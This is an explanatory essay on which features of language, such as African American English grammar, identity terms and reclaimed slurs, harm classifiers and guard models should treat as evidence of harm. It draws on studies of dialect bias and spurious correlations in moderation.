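# Which Features of Language a Harm Classifier Should Rely On

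## What harm classifiers judge, and the linguistic terms needed

A harm classifier is a model that labels or scores text as harmful under some policy. News sites and social networks use these models on comments and posts, and AI companies use them on chatbot prompts and replies. A feature is any property of a text or its setting that can change the classifier's decision, such as a word, a spelling, a grammatical pattern, the name of an ethnic group, or the previous message.

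Some of these features are more common in one social group's speech than in others'. They include several features of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans and some other people use. They also include swearing and reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt. A classifier that treats such identity-correlated features as signs of abuse will flag harmless posts from the group that uses them more often than harmless posts from other people. But removing the features can make the classifier miss hateful posts, because a slur is sometimes what makes a post hateful.

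### From text to decision

In the simplest set-up, the model gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The site's operator chooses a threshold, and software acts on each text that scores above it. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a tutorial for a widely used classifier, the sample comment receives a toxicity score of 0.9. Comment software with the plugin in The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* by default rejects anything that scores above 0.8 on the same classifier, so it would reject the sample comment. At a threshold of 0.95, the same comment would stay up.

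The score is easy to mistake for a probability of harm. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found that researchers often cut the score at an arbitrary point, such as 0.7, without reporting it. The score does not measure how severe a comment is or how many readers would object to it. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective, scaled the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a much larger share than in real traffic. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and found 2.7% unsafe.

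A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a harmless text, and a false negative, or miss, when it lets a harmful one through. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models, defines the two rates in the usual way. The false positive rate is the share of all safe texts that the model marks unsafe, and the false negative rate is the share of all unsafe texts that it marks safe. Where harm is rare, a small false positive rate still produces many false positives. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 posts with 27 harmful ones, it would flag about 24 harmful posts and about 49 harmless ones.

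Real systems differ in how they balance catching unsafe posts against flagging harmless ones. On the random Bluesky posts, Google's Gemini 3.5, with the platform's policy in its instructions, found 67% of the unsafe posts, but 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Bluesky's own moderation found 12% of the unsafe posts and flagged no harmless ones in that sample.

A false positive harms the person who wrote the text, who has a comment deleted or is refused an answer. A miss harms the person under attack and other readers or, when someone asks an AI system for help with a weapon, people who never see the conversation. The same community can suffer from both kinds of error. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective over-flags AAE, reclaimed slurs and LGBTQIA+ content while it under-detects hate against marginalised groups. They also describe a slower harm, in which AI developers used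 Perspective to filter training text for language models, and those models then learned from less of the language that the classifier had misjudged.

### Where the features come from

Perspective API, which opened in 2017, is a trained toxicity scorer. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores other attributes separately, including insult, threat, profanity and identity attack.

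*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw trained that year's version. The model first learned to restore missing stretches of text in about 4.6 billion comments and messages, mixed with multilingual web pages. This stage, called pretraining, teaches a model which words and patterns generally occur together, without any judgement of harm. Jigsaw then trained the model on 38 million records that human annotators had labelled for toxicity, and it learned which patterns raise the score. A classifier of this kind "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it. It infers the policy from what the flagged examples have in common.

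How a dataset's posts are collected partly determines what they have in common. Garg, Masud and colleagues note in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, so dataset builders search for keywords and topics likely to turn up harmful posts instead of sampling at random. This makes those words look more closely tied to harm than they are in ordinary use, even if annotators label every post correctly.

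Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They have released its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can keep studying it.

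Many of its successors are guard models, which are harm classifiers built on language models. One group uses a fixed list of harms. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started from Meta's general-purpose Llama 2 model. Their in-house red team, a group that probes AI systems for weaknesses, labeled 13,997 prompts and the responses to them under six categories, and they used three quarters of these for training. Llama Guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories, and the probability of the first word is its score. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* extends the list to 14 hazards, and NVIDIA lists the same 14 for Llama Guard 4.

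In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a guard model on about 87,000 items covering 13 kinds of risk. The model outputs three yes/no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It does not output a risk category. Much of the training data is synthetic, and some of it consists of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, in the style of "How to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. These examples train the model not to label a prompt harmful just because it contains a word like "kill".

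The other group takes a written policy along with the text. *ShieldGemma* (2024), by a team at Google, describes a model whose prompt contains the text, a definition of one harm, and the question whether the text violates it. The score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. In the setting the team used for its tests,

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, accepts any policy a developer writes and returns a verdict with its reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives a separate verdict on each policy in a list and writes out its reasoning only for cases it predicts will be hard. *LPG* (2026) has the model form a hypothesis about the user's intent before it considers the rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) replaces the written policy with a library of past decisions, which moderators can edit when the rules change.

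The distinction between fixed lists and written policies is blurry. Llama Guard also has its categories in the prompt, and its developers trained it to follow them by deleting the violated category from some prompts and changing the label to "safe". ShieldGemma was trained on 10,500 labelled examples, most of them synthetic. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. Labels and pretraining therefore shape the features that every system described here uses, and the policy text is an additional influence.

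Majumdar and colleagues tested how much the policy text adds by giving general-purpose models Bluesky's short description of each category, with or without detailed rules for applying it. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by up to 25%. But when the researchers asked for the rules behind each decision, one of the models, Gemma 4, never cited half of its 177 rules. A Llama Guard model reached an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built on, and the full policy did not close the gap. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of how eight language models handle reclaimed slurs, likewise found that only systems with the policy in the prompt responded to new instructions. Even in those systems, added definitions changed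 the models' explanations more than their decisions.

A written policy doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On the prompts in TRACE, F1 scores are about 0.87 for gpt-oss-safeguard, 0.86 for WildGuard, 0.73 for Llama Guard 3, and 0.60 for the larger ShieldGemma model tested. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning over every text takes too much compute. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content worth a closer look, so the features those classifiers rely on determine which texts are checked against the policy.

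### Hate, harassment, threats and dangerous requests

"Harmful" covers several judgements. In ShieldGemma's policy, hate speech attacks people on the basis of a protected attribute such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Harassment is malicious or intimidating content aimed at another individual for any reason. Dangerous content includes instructions for building explosives. Classifiers categorize threats differently. ShieldGemma puts physical threats under harassment, Llama Guard 3 lists threats among non-violent crimes, and Perspective scores them separately.

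A feature can matter for judging one kind of harm and be irrelevant to another. The mention of an ethnic group is relevant to whether a post is hate speech, but not to whether "I know where you park" is a threat, which depends on who is writing to whom and what has happened between them. Profanity counts toward toxicity as Perspective defines it, because the definition includes rudeness, but hate speech can contain no profanity. The danger of a request to an AI system depends on what the answer would let someone do, so a polite, well-spelled request for a nerve agent recipe is as dangerous as a rude one.

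Confusing one harm with another therefore leads a classifier to rely on the wrong features. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that set out to measure hate speech or political incivility but used Perspective's toxicity score without acknowledging the mismatch. Even for a single harm, the correct label can depend on the policy. *Case as Judge* includes a test set of 50,000 social media notes in which changing the policy changes the correct label of 10,000.

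### Dialect, register and in-group use

A dialect is a variety of a language, with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, that a community shares. In African American English (AAE), "she be working Saturdays" means that she usually works on Saturdays. The "be" marks a habit, so a speaker would not use it to describe what someone is doing right now. This use of "be" follows a grammatical rule and does not indicate the speaker's mood or intentions.

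Register is the style that a speaker chooses for a situation. A nurse may write "patient denies alcohol use" in a chart and tell a colleague "he says he hasn't been drinking". Swearing among friends and formal politeness are also matters of register. Linguists at Lancaster University note that everyone changes register many times a day, whereas other kinds of variation distinguish groups of people. In 1964, Halliday, McIntosh and Strevens described registers as "distinguished by use". The linguist Peter Trudgill wrote that registers usually differ only in vocabulary, but many also favour particular sentence patterns or rhetorical devices, so a page from the University of Pennsylvania proposes a wider definition.

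In-group use is when members of a community use among themselves an expression that belongs to or refers to that community. For example, a gay man texts his friends "dinner at eight, f-words", and they read it as affection. If a stranger sends them the same message, it may well be an insult.

The nurse changes register when turning from the chart to a colleague. The AAE speaker may keep the habitual "be" both at home and at work, though many speakers use more of the dialect's grammar at home. Changing only the sender of the dinner text can change whether it counts as in-group use, even though the wording stays the same. Dialect and register show in the wording, but in-group use depends on a relationship that the text may not reveal. Perspective scores a short text in isolation, so it gives both dinner messages the same number.

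Policies differ on whether that number should be high. The 2023 Llama Guard guidelines define a violation by its wording, counting statements that "contain slurs". Llama Guard 3 instead defines it by the act of demeaning or dehumanising people, and Chance and Chang argue that a group's own reclaimed use of a slur falls outside that definition. These definitions don't show how guard models actually treat such posts.

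### Predicting a label without being a reason for it

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that an early version of Perspective did well on its test data, and that Jigsaw had audited the human labels for accuracy. Users still found that it flagged harmless comments containing identity terms, such as "I am a gay man", as toxic. A second audit showed that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender really were toxic. The labels were correct, but the data had too few harmless comments with the same terms, so the model learned to treat the terms themselves as signs of toxicity.

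AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* later showed how arbitrary toxicity scores could be. A harmless comment in which the writer mentions being a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. AlgorithmWatch suggested that different training sets might explain the variation.

In the English training data, the word "gay" was a proxy. It predicted the label because it tended to occur near abuse, but it was not itself a reason to call a comment abusive. A test set collected in the same way would contain the same correlation, so good test results could not reveal the problem. It is still unclear whether newer models rely on the right words. Wu and colleagues asked 18 guard models to quote the words that justified their verdicts. On prompts, the best model's quotations overlapped with the reference passages at a token-level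 F1 of only 0.12, although its verdicts scored 0.88. This gap means that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a correct reason. It does not prove that the models relied on the wrong words, because most guard models are not trained to quote, and that may explain part of the gap.

For each feature, we need to know whether it predicts harm, and whether it is part of what makes the text harmful or only correlates with harm. "Gay" is an easy case because the word itself doesn't make a text harmful. A slur is harder because it can be an attack in one post and a greeting in another. A classifier that ignores the slur will stop flagging the greetings, but it will also miss some of the attacks.

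## When a predictive feature is legitimate evidence of harm

Developers of harm classifiers can use three plausible tests to decide which features a model may use. Under the prediction test, a feature is legitimate if using it brings the model's output closer to the labels. Under the invariance test, a feature is illegitimate if changing it while the rest of the post stays fixed should not affect the verdict. Under the reasons test, a feature is legitimate if it appears in the policy's account of the harm or reveals something that does. The tests give different answers about habitual "be" in "she be working Saturdays", the word "gay", and the slur in "dinner at eight, f-words".

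Researchers have no agreed standard for calling a correlation spurious either. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it does not reflect cause and effect. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning papers rarely apply that definition. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it harms someone.

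### Prediction

Ordinary training applies the prediction test automatically, since a model keeps whatever features help it match the labels. This is useful because abusive people can invent new spellings and phrases, and a model can learn these from labelled examples before any policy mentions them.

A label records what an annotator decided, and annotators make mistakes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, and 10% of the posts in each dialect are hostile. Annotators correctly label every hostile post as harmful, but they also mislabel 30% of the harmless posts in dialect A and 5% of those in dialect B. These numbers are invented, but annotation experiments have found errors of this kind.

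| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts, labelled harmful | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts, labelled harmful | 270 | 45 |
| All posts labelled harmful | 370 | 145 |
| Harmless posts, labelled harmless | 630 | 855 |

A post in dialect A has a 37% chance of being labeled harmful, compared with 14.5% for a post in dialect B. A post in either dialect has a 10% chance of being hostile, so dialect predicts the label but doesn't help predict whether a post is harmful.

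Suppose a model already recognises every hostile post. Without information about dialect, the score that best fits the labels of the harmless posts is 0.175, because annotators marked 315 of those 1,800 posts as harmful. With dialect, the best scores are 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, and the mean squared error on the harmless posts falls from 0.144 to 0.129, so dialect passes the prediction test. At a threshold of 0.5, this changes no verdicts because both scores are below it. At a threshold of 0.2, the model would flag all 900 harmless posts in dialect A and none in dialect B. Even at a high threshold, the points added for dialect A could push a borderline post above it.

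A test set from the same annotators would not expose the problem. On these labels, a classifier that flagged exactly the 200 hostile posts would be only 84% accurate and would seem to have missed 315 harmful posts.

Correct labels would fix this example, because dialect would then predict nothing. But Perspective's early trouble with "gay" arose even though the labels were right, because the training comments contained too few harmless uses of the word. So the prediction test needs a representative sample as well as correct labels. Even then, the test isn't enough. If 12% of posts in dialect A and 8% in dialect B really were hostile, dialect would predict actual harm and pass the test. But 88% of the posts in dialect A would still be harmless, and dialect would not help distinguish them from the hostile ones.

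The test can also reject a feature that matters, if developers apply it to one feature at a time. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with toy sentences about food. If negated sentences ("wasn't delicious") and plain ones are equally common among positive and negative opinions, neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the opinion, although changing either one reverses the meaning. The same can happen with a slur. In a dataset where half of all posts are harmful and half of the posts containing the f-slur are attacks, the word alone doesn't predict harm. It is informative only when combined with other features, such as whether the writer is addressing a friend.

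Finally, even if a pattern correlates with a label in the data, a particular model may not use that pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether classifiers used suspect patterns by having one language model edit a pattern out of a text while a second confirmed that the meaning had survived. They then measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. On a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, some patterns that predicted contradiction affected the predictions of BERT, an older language model, but not those of RoBERTa, a closely related model.

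### Invariance

The invariance test also involves editing a text and checking whether the prediction changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported a toxicity model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Nothing in the sentences justifies this gap, so the model was wrong to treat "gay" as evidence of toxicity.

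Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a definition. Let Z be a property that should not influence the prediction, such as dialect. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had had the value z and all else had been the same. They call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to Z when its score stays the same whatever value Z takes:

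f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from exceptions with probability zero. For dialect, this means that a post gets the same score as the post its writer would have produced in another dialect.

The model that scored harmless posts 0.30 in dialect A and 0.05 in dialect B rightly fails this test. But the developer has to decide beforehand that dialect belongs in Z, because the labels can't show whether it does. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) calls a word causal if, all else being equal, it would be expected to be a determining factor in the label. By that standard, dialect is causal in the example, because rewriting a harmless post from dialect B into dialect A raises its chance of a harmful label from 5% to 30%. A search for the causes of labels would therefore keep dialect, even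 though it causes annotators' mistakes and not harm.

Invariance tests can find faults that accuracy figures don't show. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95 on the full benchmark. Yet changing only the group reversed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. The least consistent model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women, its explanation treated that statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group, although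 the model identified the same words about another group as an attack on that group.

For some pairs, though, a classifier should score the two sentences differently, as in Garg and colleagues' example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use "gay" as an insult in internet forums but don't use "straight" that way, so a classifier that had to score both sentences equally would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. The team partly addressed this by concentrating on comments that annotators had labelled harmless, where it expected fewer such exceptions, but this makes the test depend on the labels again.

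Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain when invariance is the right demand. They define two probabilities for a feature and a label y:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, in a text that has both the feature and the label y.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label y, in a text that has neither.

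A director's name is rarely necessary or sufficient for a film review to be positive or negative, so a model classifying reviews should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but not sufficient for a contradiction, so a model that ignored it would be worse at spotting contradictions. Habitual "be" is like the director's name, as long as the label stands for harm and not for annotators' mistakes. A slur is like "not" because removing it from a post with no other hostile words may remove the attack, but adding it to a message between friends who use it affectionately does not create one.

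Features like slurs call for sensitivity tests, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) contrasts with invariance tests. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the correct label. The dinner message from a friend and the same message from a stranger differ by such a change, and a classifier given only the text cannot get both right.

Failures on such pairs are also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on two sets of sentence pairs, both meant to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share words. Where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the model was 56% accurate on one set and 94% on the other. The harder set also required grammatical knowledge that was rare in the training data. Similarly, a classifier that fails on pairs of slur posts may be relying too heavily on the slur or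 misreading the context.

### Whether the text causes the label

Training an invariant model directly requires pairing each post with its counterfactual version, which rarely exists. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what statistical pattern an invariant model must produce in ordinary data. The pattern depends on the direction of cause and effect.

Sometimes the label causes the text. If researchers ask volunteers to write hostile posts and friendly posts, the label comes first and the volunteers write to fit it. Suppose they write 200 hostile posts out of 1,000 in dialect A and 50 out of 1,000 in dialect B. A perfect classifier flags 20% of the posts in A and 5% in B. Its overall rates differ, but it flags all the hostile posts and none of the friendly ones in both dialects. The pattern to enforce is therefore equality within each label Y, which fairness researchers call equalized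 odds:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

In other datasets the text causes the label, because an annotator reads the post and then marks it. The 2,000 posts with the annotation errors are an example. A classifier that flags exactly the hostile posts flags 10% in each dialect, so its overall rates are equal, a pattern called demographic parity:

f(X) ⊥ Z.

This classifier flags 100 of the 370 posts labelled harmful in dialect A (27%) and 100 of the 145 in dialect B (69%). Training for equal rates within each label would penalise it even though it is perfect, and flagging more harmless posts in dialect A would reduce the penalty.

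The wrong penalty also made models worse in practice. Veitch and colleagues trained models to tell from an Amazon review whether the product was clothing, a case where the label shapes the text. The penalty, which enforced equal overall scores for positive and negative reviews, made the models more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

Hate speech datasets may not fit either case neatly. Eisenstein points out that one can often treat a label as either something the writer had in mind or the reader's judgement. If collectors chose posts in a way that depended on both dialect and harm, equality within labels can be the right pattern even though annotators read the text before labelling it. The proof assumes that dialect and label are linked only through selection. A dataset that combines keyword searches with annotators' errors about dialect breaks that assumption.

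Invariance can also discard good evidence. Whether a writer belongs to a targeted group affects how often they use the group's reclaimed slur, and the slur affects whether a post is an attack. A classifier invariant to group membership has to ignore the slur, because Veitch and colleagues' definition excludes any part of the text that membership influences, "even when this information is useful in every domain".

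### Holding the rest fixed

The invariance test assumes that one can change a feature without changing anything else. This is easy for pronunciation, since "shopping" and "shoppin'" are the same word, but harder for grammar. *Uses of the habitual marker*, in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures, gives the example "She be telling people she eight". Replacing "be" with "is" loses the habitual meaning. The atlas gives two translations that keep it, "She is always telling people she is eight" and "She generally tells people that she is eight years old". The first can sound like a complaint and the second sounds neutral, so a rudeness classifier might reasonably score them differently.

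Sociolinguists have argued over this problem for decades. They study variation by comparing "two or more ways of saying the same thing", and Lavandera (1978), in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, questioned how far that idea extends beyond pronunciation. Tagliamonte (2025), in *The Linguistic Variable*, agrees that the objection holds against the original definition. Sociolinguists responded by requiring only that two forms serve a similar function in conversation. Developers of a harm classifier can likewise require only that two versions match in the respects that bear on harm. But they then need to know which respects those are, and the invariance test does not identify them.

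A slur has no neutral equivalent. In the dinner message, replacing "f-words" with "gay men" keeps the meaning but loses the affection, and replacing it with "friends" removes the reference to gay men.

Experiments on dialect involve a related choice between pairs of texts with matched meanings and texts whose meanings differ. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) uses both. Matched pairs give more control, but they leave out topics and other properties that go with a dialect in real use, so they can underestimate the harm to its speakers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) adds versions in two Nigerian varieties to 260 matched pairs of African American and standard American sentences. A language model wrote these versions and two native speakers checked them. The paper acknowledges that their dialect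 features reflect what a model has learned about the varieties, so they may differ from what a community would write.

A deeper objection is that one cannot change a person's sex in a causal model and keep its supposed effects separate, because many of those effects are part of what being a man or a woman means socially. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue this in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about race. Garg and colleagues answer that they change words, not people. That answer works for "Some people are gay" but less well for "That's so gay", which is an insult because of how people have treated gay men, a history that no substitute word carries.

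### Reasons

The reasons test starts from the policy. ShieldGemma's policy, for example, defines hate speech as an attack on people because of a protected attribute, so a violation needs both a target of that kind and an attack. The word "gay" can be evidence of the target but not of the attack. The f-word can be evidence of both, though the dinner message between friends contains no attack. Habitual "be" is evidence of neither. A classifier may therefore use "gay" to work out whom a post is about, as long as it relies on other evidence of hostility.

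Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) distinguish resolving variables from proxies in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. Both are influenced by a protected attribute, such as gender. We accept that influence as non-discriminatory for a resolving variable, but we think a proxy should not affect the decision. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, according to the figures in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Department choice is a resolving variable if we accept it as a fair reason for the difference.

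For a harm classifier, the protected attribute is the writer's group, and habitual "be" is a proxy for it. An explicit threat is a resolving variable, because a policy against threats would justify flagging more posts from a group that made more of them. The developer can't assign a slur to either category without its context, because the same word can be a greeting from a member of the group it targets and an attack from an outsider.

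Kilbertus and colleagues also describe two attitudes to features that nobody has classified as proxies or resolving variables. A sceptic rejects every influence of the protected attribute unless it runs through a resolving variable, while someone with the benevolent view accepts every influence unless it runs through a proxy. Because dialects have many features, a sceptical developer would have to justify each one before a classifier could use it, and a benevolent developer would let through any proxy that nobody had identified.

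Data alone cannot settle which attitude is right in a given case. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, in general, no statistical criterion can show whether a predictor discriminates in a way that the resolving variables do not justify, because different causal structures can produce identical data. Once someone has named a proxy, however, a developer can test for its influence. A decision R shows no discrimination through a proxy P if

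Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)),

where "do" means setting the proxy to a value instead of just observing it. This is an invariance test on the overall distribution of decisions, with the reasons test supplying the property to vary.

The phrase "something it reveals" must be limited to what a feature reveals about the post itself, or the reasons test becomes the same as the prediction test. If 12% of posts in one dialect were hostile and 8% in another, dialect would help slightly in predicting hostility, but it would be evidence of how often other people wrote hostile posts. A policy against attacks concerns what this post does, and a slur aimed at a stranger is evidence of that.

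Giving reasons also makes disagreements easier to inspect. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 32% had no apparent ethical motivation. It recommends that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. A developer who calls a feature a proxy should be able to answer the same questions.

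The main objection to the reasons test is that it inherits every fault of the policy. The f-word is legitimate evidence against the dinner message, even between friends, under the 2023 Llama Guard guidelines, which count statements that "contain slurs", but not under Llama Guard 3's definition, which requires demeaning or dehumanising people. A policy that banned "uneducated" language would make habitual "be" legitimate evidence.

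Gaps in a policy can also lead a classifier to miss harm. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to the prompts, one model stopped catching some hateful statements about immigrants, a group the definition did not list. Better wording does not guarantee better decisions, though. The definition listed sex, but the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups.

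## Dialect: grammar, spelling and vocabulary

Habitual "be" is one rule in the grammar of AAE, which linguists including Lisa Green, William Labov and John Rickford have documented. Törnberg (2026) draws on their work in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, describing AAE as "fully rule-governed".

AAE speakers can leave out the copula, the form of "to be" that links a subject to what follows, so "they walking too fast" means "they are walking too fast". According to Törnberg, this happens before an adjective, a noun, a location or a verb ending in "-ing". But speakers keep the copula at the end of "that's how they are", where standard English speakers can't shorten "they are" to "they're".

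AAE also has negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation. "He don't want no teacher yelling at him" means that he doesn't want a teacher yelling at him. Spanish has negative concord too, as in "no quiero nada", which means "I don't want anything".

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, give examples of these rules and several others, including:

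| Rule | AAE | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Remote past "been" | I been knowing that | I've known that for a long time |
| "Stay" for something constant | They stay doing they own thing | They're always busy with their own affairs |
| Unmarked possessive | Somebody car was parked out there | Someone's car was parked there |
| "It" for existence | It's some coffee in the kitchen | There is coffee in the kitchen |

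In African American English (AAE), "been" can mean "for a long time", and a reader who takes it for a mistake misses that meaning. Törnberg attributes the low opinion of AAE to its lack of prestige, citing a 2016 article by Rickford and Sharese King on how courts hear vernacular speakers.

People who write AAE online often spell words as they pronounce them, as in "sittin'" or "neva". The dialect also has its own vocabulary, such as "finna", from "fixing to", which marks something about to happen. This vocabulary includes words that outsiders consider obscene and slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed.

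### Why dialect should not count as evidence of harm

The argument has four premises:

1. A harm policy concerns what a post does, such as attacking a group or threatening a person.
2. AAE grammar and spelling express things like habit, time, negation and pronunciation, which are neither hostile nor friendly.
3. A writer can therefore make the same threat, or send the same greeting, in AAE or in standard English.
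4. AAE posts are no more harmful on average than other posts, or, if they are, the average is no reason to judge a particular post more harshly.

It follows that a classifier should not raise a post's score because the post is in AAE.

The first premise describes policies against hate, harassment and threats. A forum could also require standard English, but breaking that rule would not make a post abusive. The second and third premises are more secure for grammar and spelling than for vocabulary, because an AAE word can itself be a slur or a profanity.

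The fourth premise makes an empirical claim and a moral claim. The moral claim would hold even if the empirical claim were false, because a difference in averages is evidence of what other people wrote.

The argument only rules out counting the dialect itself against the writer. A classifier can still use dialect to interpret a post. A model that recognises AAE can read "I been knowing that" correctly, and it may interpret a slur more accurately in a given post.

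### How annotators label AAE

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for a link between dialect and labels in two widely used collections of tweets. Thomas Davidson and colleagues published the first in 2017. They searched Twitter for terms from an online list of hate speech, and crowdworkers labelled 24,783 of the tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published the second in 2018. It contains about 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

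Neither collection records the writers' dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it from the words, using a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million geotagged tweets and census data on race. "AAE" in this study therefore means tweets whose words resemble those typical of Black neighbourhoods, and "white-aligned" means the same for white neighbourhoods.

The estimated probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson collection and at 0.36 with "abusive" in the Founta collection. Its correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. So annotators associated AAE mainly with rudeness, and only slightly, if at all, with hate. These correlations alone don't show that the labels were wrong, since a search for offensive terms may have turned up an unusually rude sample of AAE tweets.

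Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on held-out tweets:

| | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Wrongly classified as "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly classified as "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Wrongly classified as "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly classified as "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

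Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3% of AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. Both classifiers were also more likely to clear white-aligned tweets than AAE tweets when annotators had put them in another category.

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE. Its accuracy was 94.3%, so it misclassified 5.7% of AAE tweets. With a false positive rate of 46.3%, that is possible only if no more than about 12% of those tweets lacked the "offensive" label, so annotators must have labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive. A model trained on such data gets very few examples of harmless AAE tweets, and it can do well on the test by flagging nearly all AAE tweets. The false positive rate is also calculated only from the small remainder, and it may understate the problem because it excludes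 any harmless tweets that annotators mislabelled as offensive.

The researchers ran the classifiers on two larger collections of ordinary tweets without harm labels. On tweets sorted by estimated dialect, the Davidson classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. On tweets by 374 Black and 3,184 white survey participants, who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% and 13.5%. The second gap is probably smaller because many Black Americans write in AAE only some of the time, or never.

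With no labels to check against, a difference in scores is evidence of bias only if the two sets of tweets are equally toxic. Sap and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is "not inherently more toxic in a particular dialect", and that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms for profanity. This assumption is the empirical half of the fourth premise, and the study does not establish it. The false positive rates don't depend on it, because they are compared only across tweets that annotators had given the same label.

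The team's last experiment tested whether annotators label tweets differently when they are told the dialect or asked to consider the writer's race. Crowdworkers rated a sample of 1,351 tweets, five workers to a tweet. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was instructed to consider the writer's likely race. Workers judged that an AAE tweet could be offensive to anyone in 42.5% of ratings with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race instructions. They found the tweet personally offensive in 26.9% of ratings with the text alone and 18.0% with the race instructions, while the effect of the dialect information on this question was not statistically significant.

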